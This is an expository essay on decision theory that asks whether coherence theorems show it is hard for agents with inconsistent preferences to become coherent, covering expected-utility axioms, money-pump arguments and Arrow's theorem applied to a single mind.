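# Do the coherence theorems show that it is hard for agents with inconsistent preferences to become coherent?

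## What the theorems of 1926 to 1954 say, and what they leave open

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and preferences. An agent is anything that weighs options and picks one, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. The subject is based on a few theorems that Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Leonard Savage proved between 1926 and 1954. The theorems give conditions under which an agent is coherent, which roughly means that it chooses as if it had put a number on every possible outcome and always took the option with the highest average.

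Many agents have inconsistent preferences. For example, a person can prefer one job to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn opposite conclusions about such agents from the theorems. Some expect losses to push any capable agent into coherence, while others conclude that no real mind can become coherent. Both conclusions are about how inconsistent agents change over time, but the theorems contain little about change.

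### Preferences, lotteries and utility

Suppose someone is choosing between a cup of coffee with one lump of sugar (A), a cup with two (B) and a cup with three (C). A ≽ B means that she finds A at least as good as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. She is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, if A ≽ B and B ≽ A. She is watching her sugar, so A ≻ B ≻ C.

Any three numbers in the right order represent these preferences, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1. Such an assignment of numbers is called an ordinal utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a theorem for this simplest case, which says that an ordinal utility function over a finite set of options exists if and only if the agent can compare every pair and the comparisons never run in a circle.

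Ordinal utilities give only the order of an agent's preferences among outcomes, so their averages cannot show which of two gambles the agent prefers. Suppose one coin flip yields outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 or 4, and another yields 0 or 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second flip now has the higher average, 5 against 3.

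Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, got round this with lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Suppose a café drinker can have two lumps of sugar for certain (B), or use an erratic machine that serves one lump (A) with probability p and three lumps (C) otherwise. She will choose the machine if p is close to 1 and the two lumps if p is close to 0. Somewhere in between she is indifferent, say at p = 3/4. Now set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The machine's expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4. Since she is indifferent, u(B) must also be 3/4. The end points of the scale are arbitrary, but B is always three quarters of the way from C to A, so on a scale from 1 to 5 it would get 4.

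### The four axioms

This procedure assumes that the drinker values a lottery by its average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with conditions on preferences alone. The first edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in 1944, discussed the matter mainly in qualitative terms, and they added the axiomatic derivation as an appendix to the second edition. The usual modern version has four axioms. The letters stand for any lotteries, including sure outcomes, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

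- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options, if only by finding them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some p from 0 to 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Nothing is so good or so bad that no probability can balance it.

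The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is then as follows. An agent's preferences over the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) is the sum, over the outcomes, of each outcome's probability in L times its utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit.

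The proof from axioms to utilities starts by assigning the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, every outcome in between is as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that lottery becomes the outcome's utility. By independence, the agent can swap each prize in a complicated lottery for its equivalent without making the whole better or worse. The proof also assumes that a lottery over lotteries counts the same as a simple lottery with the same final odds. The complicated lottery therefore reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and that chance equals the original lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers the larger of two such chances, it prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

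The converse, that any agent with an expected-utility function satisfies the axioms, follows almost entirely from basic facts about numbers, such as that any two can be compared and that "at least as large as" is transitive. This is the half that matters for inconsistent agents, because it implies that an agent that breaks even one of the axioms has no expected-utility function.

Results of this kind are representation theorems. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) calls this one a "classical coherence theorem", but other writers dispute that label.

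Each of the axioms can be questioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with completeness by comparing two more literate people in the world with two more people who live to sixty. Someone may have no view on which is better without thinking them exactly equal. Many people feel that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, which conflicts with continuity, though most of them would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The most famous counterexample is to independence, and is discussed below.

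### Beliefs

The lotteries so far have come with probabilities, but in most choices the agent has to use its own credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. In 1926 Ramsey sketched a way to derive credences and utilities together from preferences. He also remarked that someone whose credences break the laws of probability would accept a set of bets, later called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. De Finetti independently reached the same idea within a few years.

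Savage gave the full theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In it, an agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, then there are a unique probability function P and a utility function u such that the agent ranks each act f by the sum of u(f(s)) · P(s) over the states s. The converse is false, because Savage included some axioms to make the proof work, such as one under which the agent can divide the states of the world ever more finely, and an agent can violate those and still maximize expected utility.

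### Why a cycle has no utility function

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, has a different coffee drinker. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and where she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar. So A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so C ≻ A. Each of these preferences is sensible enough alone. Now suppose that some function u represented all three:

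u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

No number is greater than itself, so there is no such function.

The argument uses no lotteries or probabilities, only what it means for numbers to represent preferences. It implies that any coherent preferences this drinker might come to have must leave out at least one of her three present ones.

Leaving ties aside, there are six ways to rank the three cups. Three of these keep two of her preferences and reverse the third: A ≻ B ≻ C (the order of the drinker who is watching her sugar), B ≻ C ≻ A, and C ≻ A ≻ B. The other three keep only one preference each. All six satisfy completeness and transitivity, so the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another.

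An agent whose preferences are merely incomplete, meaning that it has not ranked some pair of options, may be able to become coherent by adding preferences without giving any up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that it be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other requirements.

Preferences can also conflict without forming a cycle. The French economist Maurice Allais published the standard case in 1953. In one version, 100 numbered tickets decide the prize. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and go for the $2,500 in the second. If they were maximizing expected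 utility, the first choice would imply, after subtracting what the two options share, that

0.34 · u($2,400) > 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0).

The second choice implies the same inequality the other way round. So no utility function fits both, and the axiom at fault is independence.

Allais gave Savage a pair of choices like this over lunch, and Savage's answers contradicted his own theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage describes thinking the matter over and reversing his second choice, which he came to see as correcting an error. This is a small, well-documented case of an agent becoming more coherent, but the theorem played only a limited part in it. Savage could learn from the theorem that his two choices were inconsistent, but not which one to reverse, since reversing the first would also have restored consistency.

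### Three claims that are easy to run together

Each theorem concerns one set of preferences at one moment, and shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms have a certain numerical representation. The theorems don't include a second set of preferences for the agent to move to, a period in which to move, or a measure of how hard moving would be. Any conclusion about becoming coherent therefore needs at least one further premise, and which premise it needs depends on which of three claims is in question.

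One claim is that an agent ought to be coherent. Gustafsson defends this claim by treating the axioms as requirements of rationality and arguing for them with money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent with inconsistent preferences paying for something it could have kept for free. He assumes that agents do not revise their preferences partway through a decision problem. That restriction is reasonable if the aim is to show that the preferences are irrational, but it means that the arguments never examine an agent changing its preferences to become coherent. Ramsey gave subjective probability a psychological reading in 1926, but in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note of 1929, he treated it instead as a consistency condition, a standard that people can fail to meet without refuting it. By the 1980s experiments had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates, and the usual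 reply was that how people do choose cannot refute a theory of how they should. Shafer (1986) disagreed in *Savage Revisited*, arguing that Savage's case for his postulates itself relies on factual assumptions and that experiments had refuted some of them.

A different claim, that agents tend to become coherent, is a prediction and needs a mechanism. Levine suggests competition. An agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way around a cycle and end up poorer, so over time competition may favor agents that look like maximizers. But this kind of selection can remove inconsistent agents instead of reforming them, so a population could become coherent without any member becoming coherent. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) describe something closer to reform. Someone with a cycle who faces all three options at once is "frozen", because for each option there is a better one, and this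 may lead him to rethink his preferences and remove the cycle. This is a plausible guess about psychology rather than a theorem, and it fits Savage's second thoughts after lunch with Allais.

The remaining claim is that becoming coherent is hard. It is compatible with the other two, because there can be strong pressure toward a state that is difficult to reach, and a standard can be correct even if few agents meet it (unless one holds that nobody ought to do what they cannot). A proof that becoming coherent is hard would therefore leave the case for coherence largely intact. Likewise, a proof that incoherence leaves an agent worse off would not show that the agent can become coherent.

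### Five things "hard" could mean

"Hard" has several meanings, some about the agent's motives and some about its resources, and an agent can face one kind of difficulty without the others.

- No reason to start. An agent has to judge a change in its preferences by the preferences it has now. The second coffee drinker knows that any coherent successor would lack at least one of her present preferences, and so would sometimes choose against it. She may see no improvement in that, even if she agrees that her preferences form a cycle.

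- No single target. Three different orders keep two of her three preferences, and the axioms do not rank them. An agent might be quite willing to reform and still have no grounds for picking one coherent successor over another.

- Too much computation. Three cups have six possible orders, but ten options have 3,628,800 and twenty have more than two quintillion. A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, since there may be a shortcut (nobody alphabetizes a bookshelf by trying every arrangement). The question is whether repair, replacing inconsistent preferences with coherent ones, is tractable: whether the time it takes grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. A separate cost arises in acting coherently. Levine counts it as a serious drawback of the classical picture that the agent needs unlimited computing power, to update its beliefs exactly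 and to search an exponentially large space of possible futures.

- Losses on the way. An agent that mends its preferences one at a time passes through stages at which they are still inconsistent. It may do worse at some of those stages than if it had left its preferences alone, so that coherence would be worth having but the first steps toward it would not.

- Conflict with principles that the agent will not give up. The second drinker's cycle is no accident. It comes from two rules: take less sugar when you cannot taste the difference, and take the sweeter cup when you can. With these three cups the rules always produce the cycle. She has no trouble with computation, since there are only six orders to look through, but each of the six breaks one of her rules somewhere. As long as she holds on to both, no coherent ranking of the cups is open to her.

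## Money pumps: what a cycle of preferences can cost

The second coffee drinker can keep both of her rules if she accepts the cycle of preferences they produce. The cycle may cost her money, depending on the trades other people offer her. Someone who knew her preferences could try to exploit them with a money pump.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. A department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). One step in rank matters more to Mr. S. than $500, so he prefers A to B and B to C. But the $1,000 between A and C outweighs the difference in rank, so he prefers C to A.

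Davidson and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that something is wrong here. A rational choice, they suggest, picks an option to which the agent prefers no other, and Mr. S. has no such option. They then let the department head go to work on him. For $25 Mr. S. can have B instead of C, and for another $25 he can have A instead of B. He is walking away satisfied when the department head remembers that he would rather have C than A, and offers to arrange that too. (The term "money pump" dates from 1965, according to *Money-Pump Arguments*.)

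The complaint that Mr. S. cannot choose among the three jobs is the easier one to answer. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, points out that someone's preferences between pairs of options need not determine which he would prefer out of all three. Mr. S. could pick at random, or weigh the three jobs afresh and be content with the result. But the department head only offers him a choice between two jobs at a time, and Mr. S. has a clear preference between any two.

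### Two rounds at a cent a trade

Suppose that the department head charges one cent instead of $25, and that Mr. S. starts with A and a dollar in his pocket.

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A | $1.00 |
| 1 | A | C | $0.99 |
| 2 | C | B | $0.98 |
| 3 | B | A | $0.97 |
| 4 | A | C | $0.96 |
| 5 | C | B | $0.95 |
| 6 | B | A | $0.94 |

Mr. S. prefers the result of each trade to what he had before it. Yet after three trades he has the job he started with and three cents less. His dollar would pay for 33 such rounds.

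### An agent that sees the trades coming

In the table, Mr. S. treats each trade as if it were the last. If he knew that the department head meant to lead him in a circle, he could stop trading. The philosopher Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986, and according to Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight*, the claim that cyclic agents are exploitable had fallen out of favor by the end of the century. The objection is fair, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do does not necessarily show that you are irrational. The pump can reveal a fault in Mr. S.'s preferences only if he knows the whole series of offers in advance.

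We can then work out what he should do by backward induction. We start with the last choice, predict what he would do there, and use that prediction to settle the choice before it. Suppose there is one round of three offers, and the department head makes no more offers after the first refusal.

1. At the last offer, Mr. S. would hold B and 98 cents, and could have A and 97 cents. He prefers A to B, so he would accept.
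2. At the middle offer, he would hold C and 99 cents. Accepting B would lead on to A and 97 cents, as he has just worked out. He prefers C to A, so he would refuse.
3. At the opening offer, he holds A and a dollar. Accepting leads to C and 99 cents, where he would stop. He prefers C to A, so he accepts.

He does better by taking the first trade and refusing the second than by refusing the first. He pays a cent for a job he prefers to the one he had, and he avoids being money-pumped.

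In 1997 Rabinowicz got around this defense by making the exploiter persistent. When Mr. S. refuses an offer, the department head now repeats it at the next stage, and there are three stages in all. What Mr. S. ends up with depends only on how many trades he makes. With no trades he keeps A and the dollar, with one he has C and 99 cents, with two he has B and 98 cents, and with three he has A and 97 cents.

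1. At the last stage he accepts whatever is on offer, because he prefers it to what he holds and nothing comes after it.
2. At the middle stage he knows this. If he has already traded once, accepting leads to A (three trades) and refusing to B (two trades), so he accepts. If he has not traded yet, accepting leads to B and refusing to C, so he accepts then as well.
3. At the opening stage he therefore expects to accept both later offers whatever he does now. Accepting leads to A and 97 cents, and refusing leads to B and 98 cents. He prefers A to B, so he accepts.

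Mr. S. makes all three trades and pays three cents to end up with the job he started with. Refusing an offer no longer stops the department head from making more. It only leaves Mr. S. one step further back on the cycle, with a job he likes less. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments are too small to reverse any preference.

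A weakness of backward induction is that it assumes Mr. S. would choose rationally even at points he could reach only by choosing irrationally. Suppose he expects that he would choose badly after accepting the opening offer and end up with C, but choose well after refusing it and end up with B. Then it is rational to refuse. The mistakes he predicts would all follow an irrational move, and it is hard to see why rationality should require him to trust himself to choose well after one.

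### Paying up front

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness by changing the order of the offers. Mr. S. again starts with A. The department head first offers to let him pay a cent to keep A and get no further offers (outcome A−). If he declines, he can swap A for B at no charge. If he declines that too, he can swap A for C at no charge. Accepting either swap also ends the offers, and Mr. S. knows all of this from the start.

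1. At the offer of C, he would accept, since he prefers C to A.
2. At the offer of B, accepting gives him B and refusing leads to C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept.
3. At the invitation to pay, accepting gives him A− and refusing leads to B. He would give up a cent to have A rather than B, so he pays.

Mr. S. knowingly pays money for nothing. He would like to keep both A and the cent, but he foresees that if he tried, he would swap A for B, because otherwise he would later swap A for C. Decision theorists call his strategy dominated, because it is worse by his own preferences than another he could have followed, which was to refuse every offer.

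Since every acceptance is final, the argument requires much less self-trust than before. Mr. S. has to trust himself to choose rationally only if he has made no irrational choice so far. If declining to pay were rational, he would reach the offer of B without having made a mistake. If declining B were rational too, he would also reach the offer of C without a mistake, and take it. But he prefers B to C, so declining B cannot be rational, and he would take B. Since he prefers A− to B, declining to pay cannot be rational either.

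The same paper has a ruinous version with a little over a hundred million offers, in which the agent pays $1,000,000.02 up front to keep A. This works only if Mr. S. would pay one more cent for the job he prefers at every level of expense up to a million dollars, which is a strong assumption about a man choosing between salaries of $5,000 and $6,000. The one-cent version is much more believable, but it is also more believable that Mr. S. can live with that loss.

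In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) tried to construct a money pump that does not rely on backward induction. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz set it out, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and each trade swaps a unit of one good for a unit of another that it prefers. The agent prefers to make each trade regardless of whether it makes the others, and after three trades it has one unit of each good again but less money. The argument requires that the goods come in units and that the agent's desire for another unit not depend on how many it already has. Its starting point is also unrealistic for goods such as professorships, since few people hold three at once.

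### What the upfront pump assumes

Mr. S. has to know in advance which offers will come and what will follow from each answer. The department head has to know what Mr. S. values. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who pays a dollar to move from one city to another, a dollar to move back, and so on a thousand times. The traveler may simply like the journeys, so the payments alone don't show that this is a money pump.

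Gustafsson handles such cases by including everything the agent cares about in the description of each outcome. Without a limit on how finely outcomes are described, any behavior would count as consistent. Mr. S., for example, could say that A-after-B is a different job from A-after-C. So *Money-Pump Arguments* adds a rule that two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The rule is sensible, but it goes beyond pure logic, and people can disagree about what rationality requires.

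Another assumption is that a small enough payment does not reverse a preference. Gustafsson argues that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so would give up something for it. If even the smallest coin is too much, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of getting one. The payment can also be anything the agent cares about, not just money. The agent's preferences must also stay the same throughout the offers. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 1955 that they would reconsider their verdict if Mr. S. had changed his mind about A and C between choices.

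The most disputed assumption is decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach. When Mr. S. is offered C, for example, he must choose just as he would if he had only now come into the room and found A in his hand and C on the table. What he turned down earlier and what he promised himself are irrelevant. A forum post titled *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to this. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability outright and favors "updateless" agents, which roughly means agents that act on the policy that looked best before anything happened instead of deciding afresh at each point.

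### Sticking to a plan, and looking back

Without separability, Mr. S. can avoid the money pump. He decides at the outset to refuse every offer, sticks to that decision even when offered C at the end, and keeps A and his dollar. The philosopher Edward McClennen, who defended this policy in 1990, called it resolute choice. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies by asking how the plan can still determine what Mr. S. chooses when he is offered C.

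Perhaps Mr. S. still prefers C but refuses it anyway. Gustafsson thinks this is plainly irrational. The preference is supposed to reflect everything Mr. S. cares about, and whatever the plan was protecting him from is no longer an option.

Or perhaps making the plan changes what he prefers, so that he now prefers A to C. Gustafsson answers that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", since Mr. S. has escaped only by giving up the preferences under attack. This seems right. If Mr. S. keeps his other two preferences, he now ranks A above B and B above C. That order is consistent, so he has become coherent, at least until the department head leaves. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences would have to appear in the tree as a further option, and that it might have a large enough downside for Mr. S. to turn it down.

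A third possibility is that the plan leaves Mr. S. unable to accept C, but Gustafsson objects that this, too, adds an option that the original problem did not contain. Rabinowicz disagrees with objections of this kind. He argues that a resolute agent still has a real choice at each offer and could deviate from the plan, so the problem is unchanged. But he considers resoluteness desirable rather than a requirement of rationality. Self-control over time varies between people and improves with training.

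Mr. S. might also look back instead of planning ahead, and refuse to pay for A now because he once had it for free. Gustafsson calls this honoring a sunk cost. Once Mr. S. can no longer keep A for free, the fact that he once could is no reason to turn down the better of the two remaining jobs. That is convincing for the last trade of the 1955 pump, but less so for the upfront pump, where Mr. S. decides while he still has A. Gustafsson argues that Mr. S. should treat A as lost even then, because he can predict that he will not keep it. But only his own later choices would prevent him from keeping A, and the two sides disagree about whether he must treat those choices as fixed.

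Thoma (2024), replying in *Preferences* to Chrisoula Andreou's book *Choosing Well* (2023), sets out a more systematic way to escape the pump. One option beats another if the agent prefers it, and covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. A covers A− because A beats A− and also beats B, the only option A− beats. None of A, B and C is covered. The rule is that an agent must not foreseeably finish a series of choices with a covered option, even if avoiding this means going against a preference on the way. Thoma points out that Mr. S. would have to go against a preference anyway if he chose from all the outcomes at once, since he would prefer some other outcome to whichever one he picked.

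Gustafsson has a pump for agents that apply a weaker form of the covering rule. They avoid branches that lead to covered options but still follow their preferences at the final choice. Suppose Mr. S. holds a ticket that will give him A, B or C with equal chances, and he can pay one cent to prevent any later offer. If he declines, the department head will wait for the draw and then offer him, for two cents, the job he prefers to the one he drew. He would accept whichever job he drew, which would leave him with the same equal chances of A, B and C but two cents poorer, so he pays the one cent at the start. An agent prepared to refuse the swap after the draw, as Thoma's rule requires, would pay nothing.

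The dispute is therefore about whether standards of rationality apply to single choices or to whole series of them. The mathematics of money pumps does not settle this. An agent that follows Thoma's rule keeps its cyclic preferences without losing money, so the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to change them.

### Some possible situation

The upfront pump works against any agent that has a cycle of strict preferences, decides each choice by what lies ahead, and will pay something for what it prefers. For any such agent, there is a possible series of offers, all known to it in advance, that leaves it with less than it could have kept by refusing them all. Not every series of offers does this. For example, Mr. S. came away with a job he liked better than his old one when he faced the department head who gave up at the first refusal. With additional assumptions, Gustafsson builds further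 pumps for agents that break the other axioms, including completeness.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee that an agent gets the most it could have had. Suppose an exploiter offers an endless series of ever larger sums, but takes everything back with a penalty from anyone who never stops. Wherever a perfectly coherent agent stops, it could have had more by stopping later. For this reason, *Money-Pump Arguments* counts only paying for what one could have kept for free as a sign of irrationality, not merely missing out on a gain.

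Rabinowicz, who invented the pump with the persistent exploiter, doubts that even this kind of loss proves irrationality. He imagines a couple who own their property jointly. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, while her husband prefers Z to Y. An exploiter can get her to trade X for Y, him to trade Y for Z, and her to trade Z for X, charging for each trade. The couple then has X again and is three payments poorer, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences or has made a foolish choice. Rabinowicz thinks that a single person at different times can be somewhat like this couple. The comparison is imperfect, since Mr. S. has the same preferences at every stage, but it shows that the whole can lose money without any of its parts making a mistake.

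Gustafsson considers it irrelevant to his purpose how often anyone meets a money pump. In his view, whether someone is rational should not depend on which situations he happens to land in, so one possible situation is enough to show that his preferences are irrational. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, took the same view of Dutch books, the betting counterpart of money pumps. Lewis said that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and that the point is the contradiction in the agent's opinions rather than the risk of losing money.

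This is a reasonable position if the claim is that agents ought to be coherent. But a forecast that they will become coherent depends heavily on how often they meet someone who exploits their preferences. A cyclic agent that never meets an exploiter loses nothing, and one that meets an exploiter once a year and pays a cent may have more important problems. Even a heavy loss would not by itself change the agent's preferences. In the upfront pump, Mr. S. understands exactly why he is paying, and after he has paid he still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

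## Arrow's theorem applied to one mind: conflicting standards and impossible combinations

Mr. S. has a cycle because he cares about both rank and salary. The mathematician Kenneth May thought that anyone who judges by several standards at once was liable to have one too. For *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Partner A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich.

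| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B on intelligence and wealth. B beats C on intelligence and looks. C beats A on looks and wealth. So a student who always takes the partner who is better on two of the three standards will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Seventeen of the 62 students had exactly this cycle, and the other 45 ranked the partners consistently. Three choices between pairs have eight possible outcomes, six of which are rankings and two of which are cycles. If all the students had flipped coins, about eight of them would have had this particular cycle, less than half the actual number. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately. That is a strong conclusion to draw from an experiment in which most students were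 consistent even though he had arranged the partners to produce a cycle. Psychologists still argue about how many of the cycles in experiments like this are settled preferences and how many are careless answers.

The best evidence that some cycles are more than carelessness comes from experiments designed to elicit them. Suppose three gambles each pay one of three sums with equal probability: $2, $4 or $9 for the first, $1, $6 or $8 for the second, and $3, $5 or $7 for the third. All three pay $5 on average. But when two are played against each other, the first pays more than the second five times out of nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first just as often. So someone who prefers whichever gamble is more likely to pay more has cyclic preferences. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found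 that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they allowed for several kinds of random error.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described the pattern in May's table: three voters can rank three candidates so that the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. (May's students had the same cycle as a group, voting 39 to 23 for A over B, 57 to 5 for B over C, and 33 to 29 for C over A.) When a majority cycle has to produce a decision, the order of the comparisons determines the result, because the partner left out of the first comparison always wins. If a student compares A with B first and then the winner with C, she ends up with C. If she starts with B and C, she ends up with A.

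### Arrow's five conditions

Perhaps two out of three is a bad rule. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining voters' rankings could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that May used Arrow's framework to study the preferences of one person, with standards in place of voters. Applied to one person, Arrow's five conditions are as follows.

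- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an answer however the standards rank the options.
- Ordering: the answer is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Unanimity: if one option is better than another on every standard, it is better overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall verdict on two options depends only on how those two compare on each standard, and not on where any third option stands.
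- Non-dictatorship: there is no single standard that decides every comparison on which it has a preference, whatever the other standards favor.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are three or more options and two or more standards. The rule of preferring whichever option is better by at least two out of three standards satisfies every condition except ordering.

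If we leave ties aside, May's table shows why the conditions clash with three standards and three options. Any rule that satisfies the first four conditions must rank the options, so it cannot agree with all three two-to-one majorities, which form a cycle. If it returns A ≻ B ≻ C, it puts A above C, although A is better only on intelligence and C is better on both looks and wealth. By independence, intelligence must then outweigh looks and wealth whenever the three standards rank A and C this way, wherever they place B.

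Now suppose the order on intelligence is A, C, B, while C comes first on both looks and wealth, with A and B following in either order. Intelligence still gives A ≻ C. All three standards put C above B, so unanimity gives C ≻ B. By transitivity, A ≻ B. This holds however A and B compare on looks and wealth, so intelligence alone has decided between them. By independence, it does so in every other case too. Repeating the argument with the options in different places shows that intelligence decides every pair, so it is a dictator. If the rule had returned a different ranking at the start, the dictator might have been looks or wealth.

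Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that any rule that gives up the ordering condition but keeps Arrow's other conditions will sometimes produce a cycle through every option, however many there are. An agent with such a cycle has no best option. Requiring only strict preferences to be transitive does not help much either, since Allan Gibbard showed that each standard in some group would then have a veto.

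### One agent does not need a rule for every case

A person with several standards can have coherent preferences despite Arrow's theorem. The theorem is about rules that work for every possible set of rankings, but May's students had only one set in front of them. In that set no partner is better than another on all three standards, so unanimity does not exclude any of the six possible rankings. A student with a cycle could adopt any of them. She would not violate independence, because it only restricts how the overall ranking changes from one set of rankings to another.

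The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by the philosopher Susan Hurley about moral standards. A voting system has to handle any preferences the voters might have had. But a moral standard such as fairness ranks a given set of options in just one way, so a rule for combining standards doesn't need to cover other rankings of those options.

This reply works for a fixed set of options, but people keep meeting new ones. The next three partners may be ranked differently, and an agent that wants to treat them the same way as the last three does need something like a rule. Versions of Arrow's theorem from 1976 cover a single set of rankings by adding a rule of this kind, which requires the same overall verdict on any two pairs of options that show the same pattern of better and worse across the standards. This is too strict, because the size of the differences can matter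 too. B may be slightly poorer than A and much better-looking, while another partner is much poorer than A and only slightly better-looking. The pattern is the same, but a sensible person could easily decide the two cases differently.

Some sets of standards never produce Condorcet's pattern. Suppose someone is deciding whether to keep her house cold, warm or hot. Cold is cheapest and hot is most expensive. Laundry dries best when the house is hot and worst when it is cold. For comfort, she likes warm best, then hot, then cold. Warm beats each of the others on two of the three standards, and hot beats cold on two, so there is no cycle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority rule gives a ranking if the number of voters is odd and the options lie on a line where each voter has a favorite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. His result also applies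 when standards take the place of voters.

Independence is also harder to defend for one mind than for an election, because one of the usual arguments for it concerns dishonest voters. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each candidate points for its place on every ballot. This always produces a ranking, but it violates independence, and a voter can help her favorite by falsely ranking its strongest rival last. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was intended for honest people. Someone choosing a partner by intelligence, looks and wealth has no dishonest voters to worry about, so she can use Borda's method safely, but on May's table it gives her only a three-way tie.

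### How much better?

A ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another. Most people have some idea of the size of these differences when they weigh looks against wealth, and using that information is the most natural way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2011), asked how an AI could combine the values many people would have after careful reflection into one utility function. Arrow's theorem rules this out if the AI has only rankings to work with, but Muehlhauser suggested that neuroscience had found the extra information it would need in the brain. Neurons represent the value of an option by how fast they fire, so he thought that preferences came with a natural unit, action potentials per second, and that the theorem was no obstacle.

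The numbers also have to be comparable. You can score looks and wealth each out of ten and still not know how many points of wealth make up for one point of looks. The economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds unless the numbers are comparable between people. In a comment on lukeprog's post, Wei Dai objected that the scale on which someone's brain happens to represent her preferences is no moral basis for combining them with other people's. Another commenter pointed out that a person who multiplied her own utilities by 100 would make the same choices but have a hundred times the influence on the total.

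A common unit looks more promising inside a single brain. Muehlhauser's separate post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, which does not use Arrow's theorem, describes three systems the brain uses to value options. One plans ahead with a model of the world. Another repeats whatever worked before, so a rat trained to press a lever for cheese would keep pressing it after someone poisoned the cheese. A third consists of built-in reactions, such as approaching food even when an experimenter makes the food move away as the animal approaches. If the brain combined only the rankings from these systems, Arrow's theorem would apply to the combination.

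Muehlhauser suggested that, on reflection, people might accept the values of the planning system and reject those of the other two. In Arrow's terms, that would make the planning system a dictator. Non-dictatorship is much less compelling for parts of a brain than for citizens, because we don't owe a fair hearing to a habit such as pressing a lever. But Muehlhauser also reported the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that love and friendship might turn out to be among the values of the two rejected systems.

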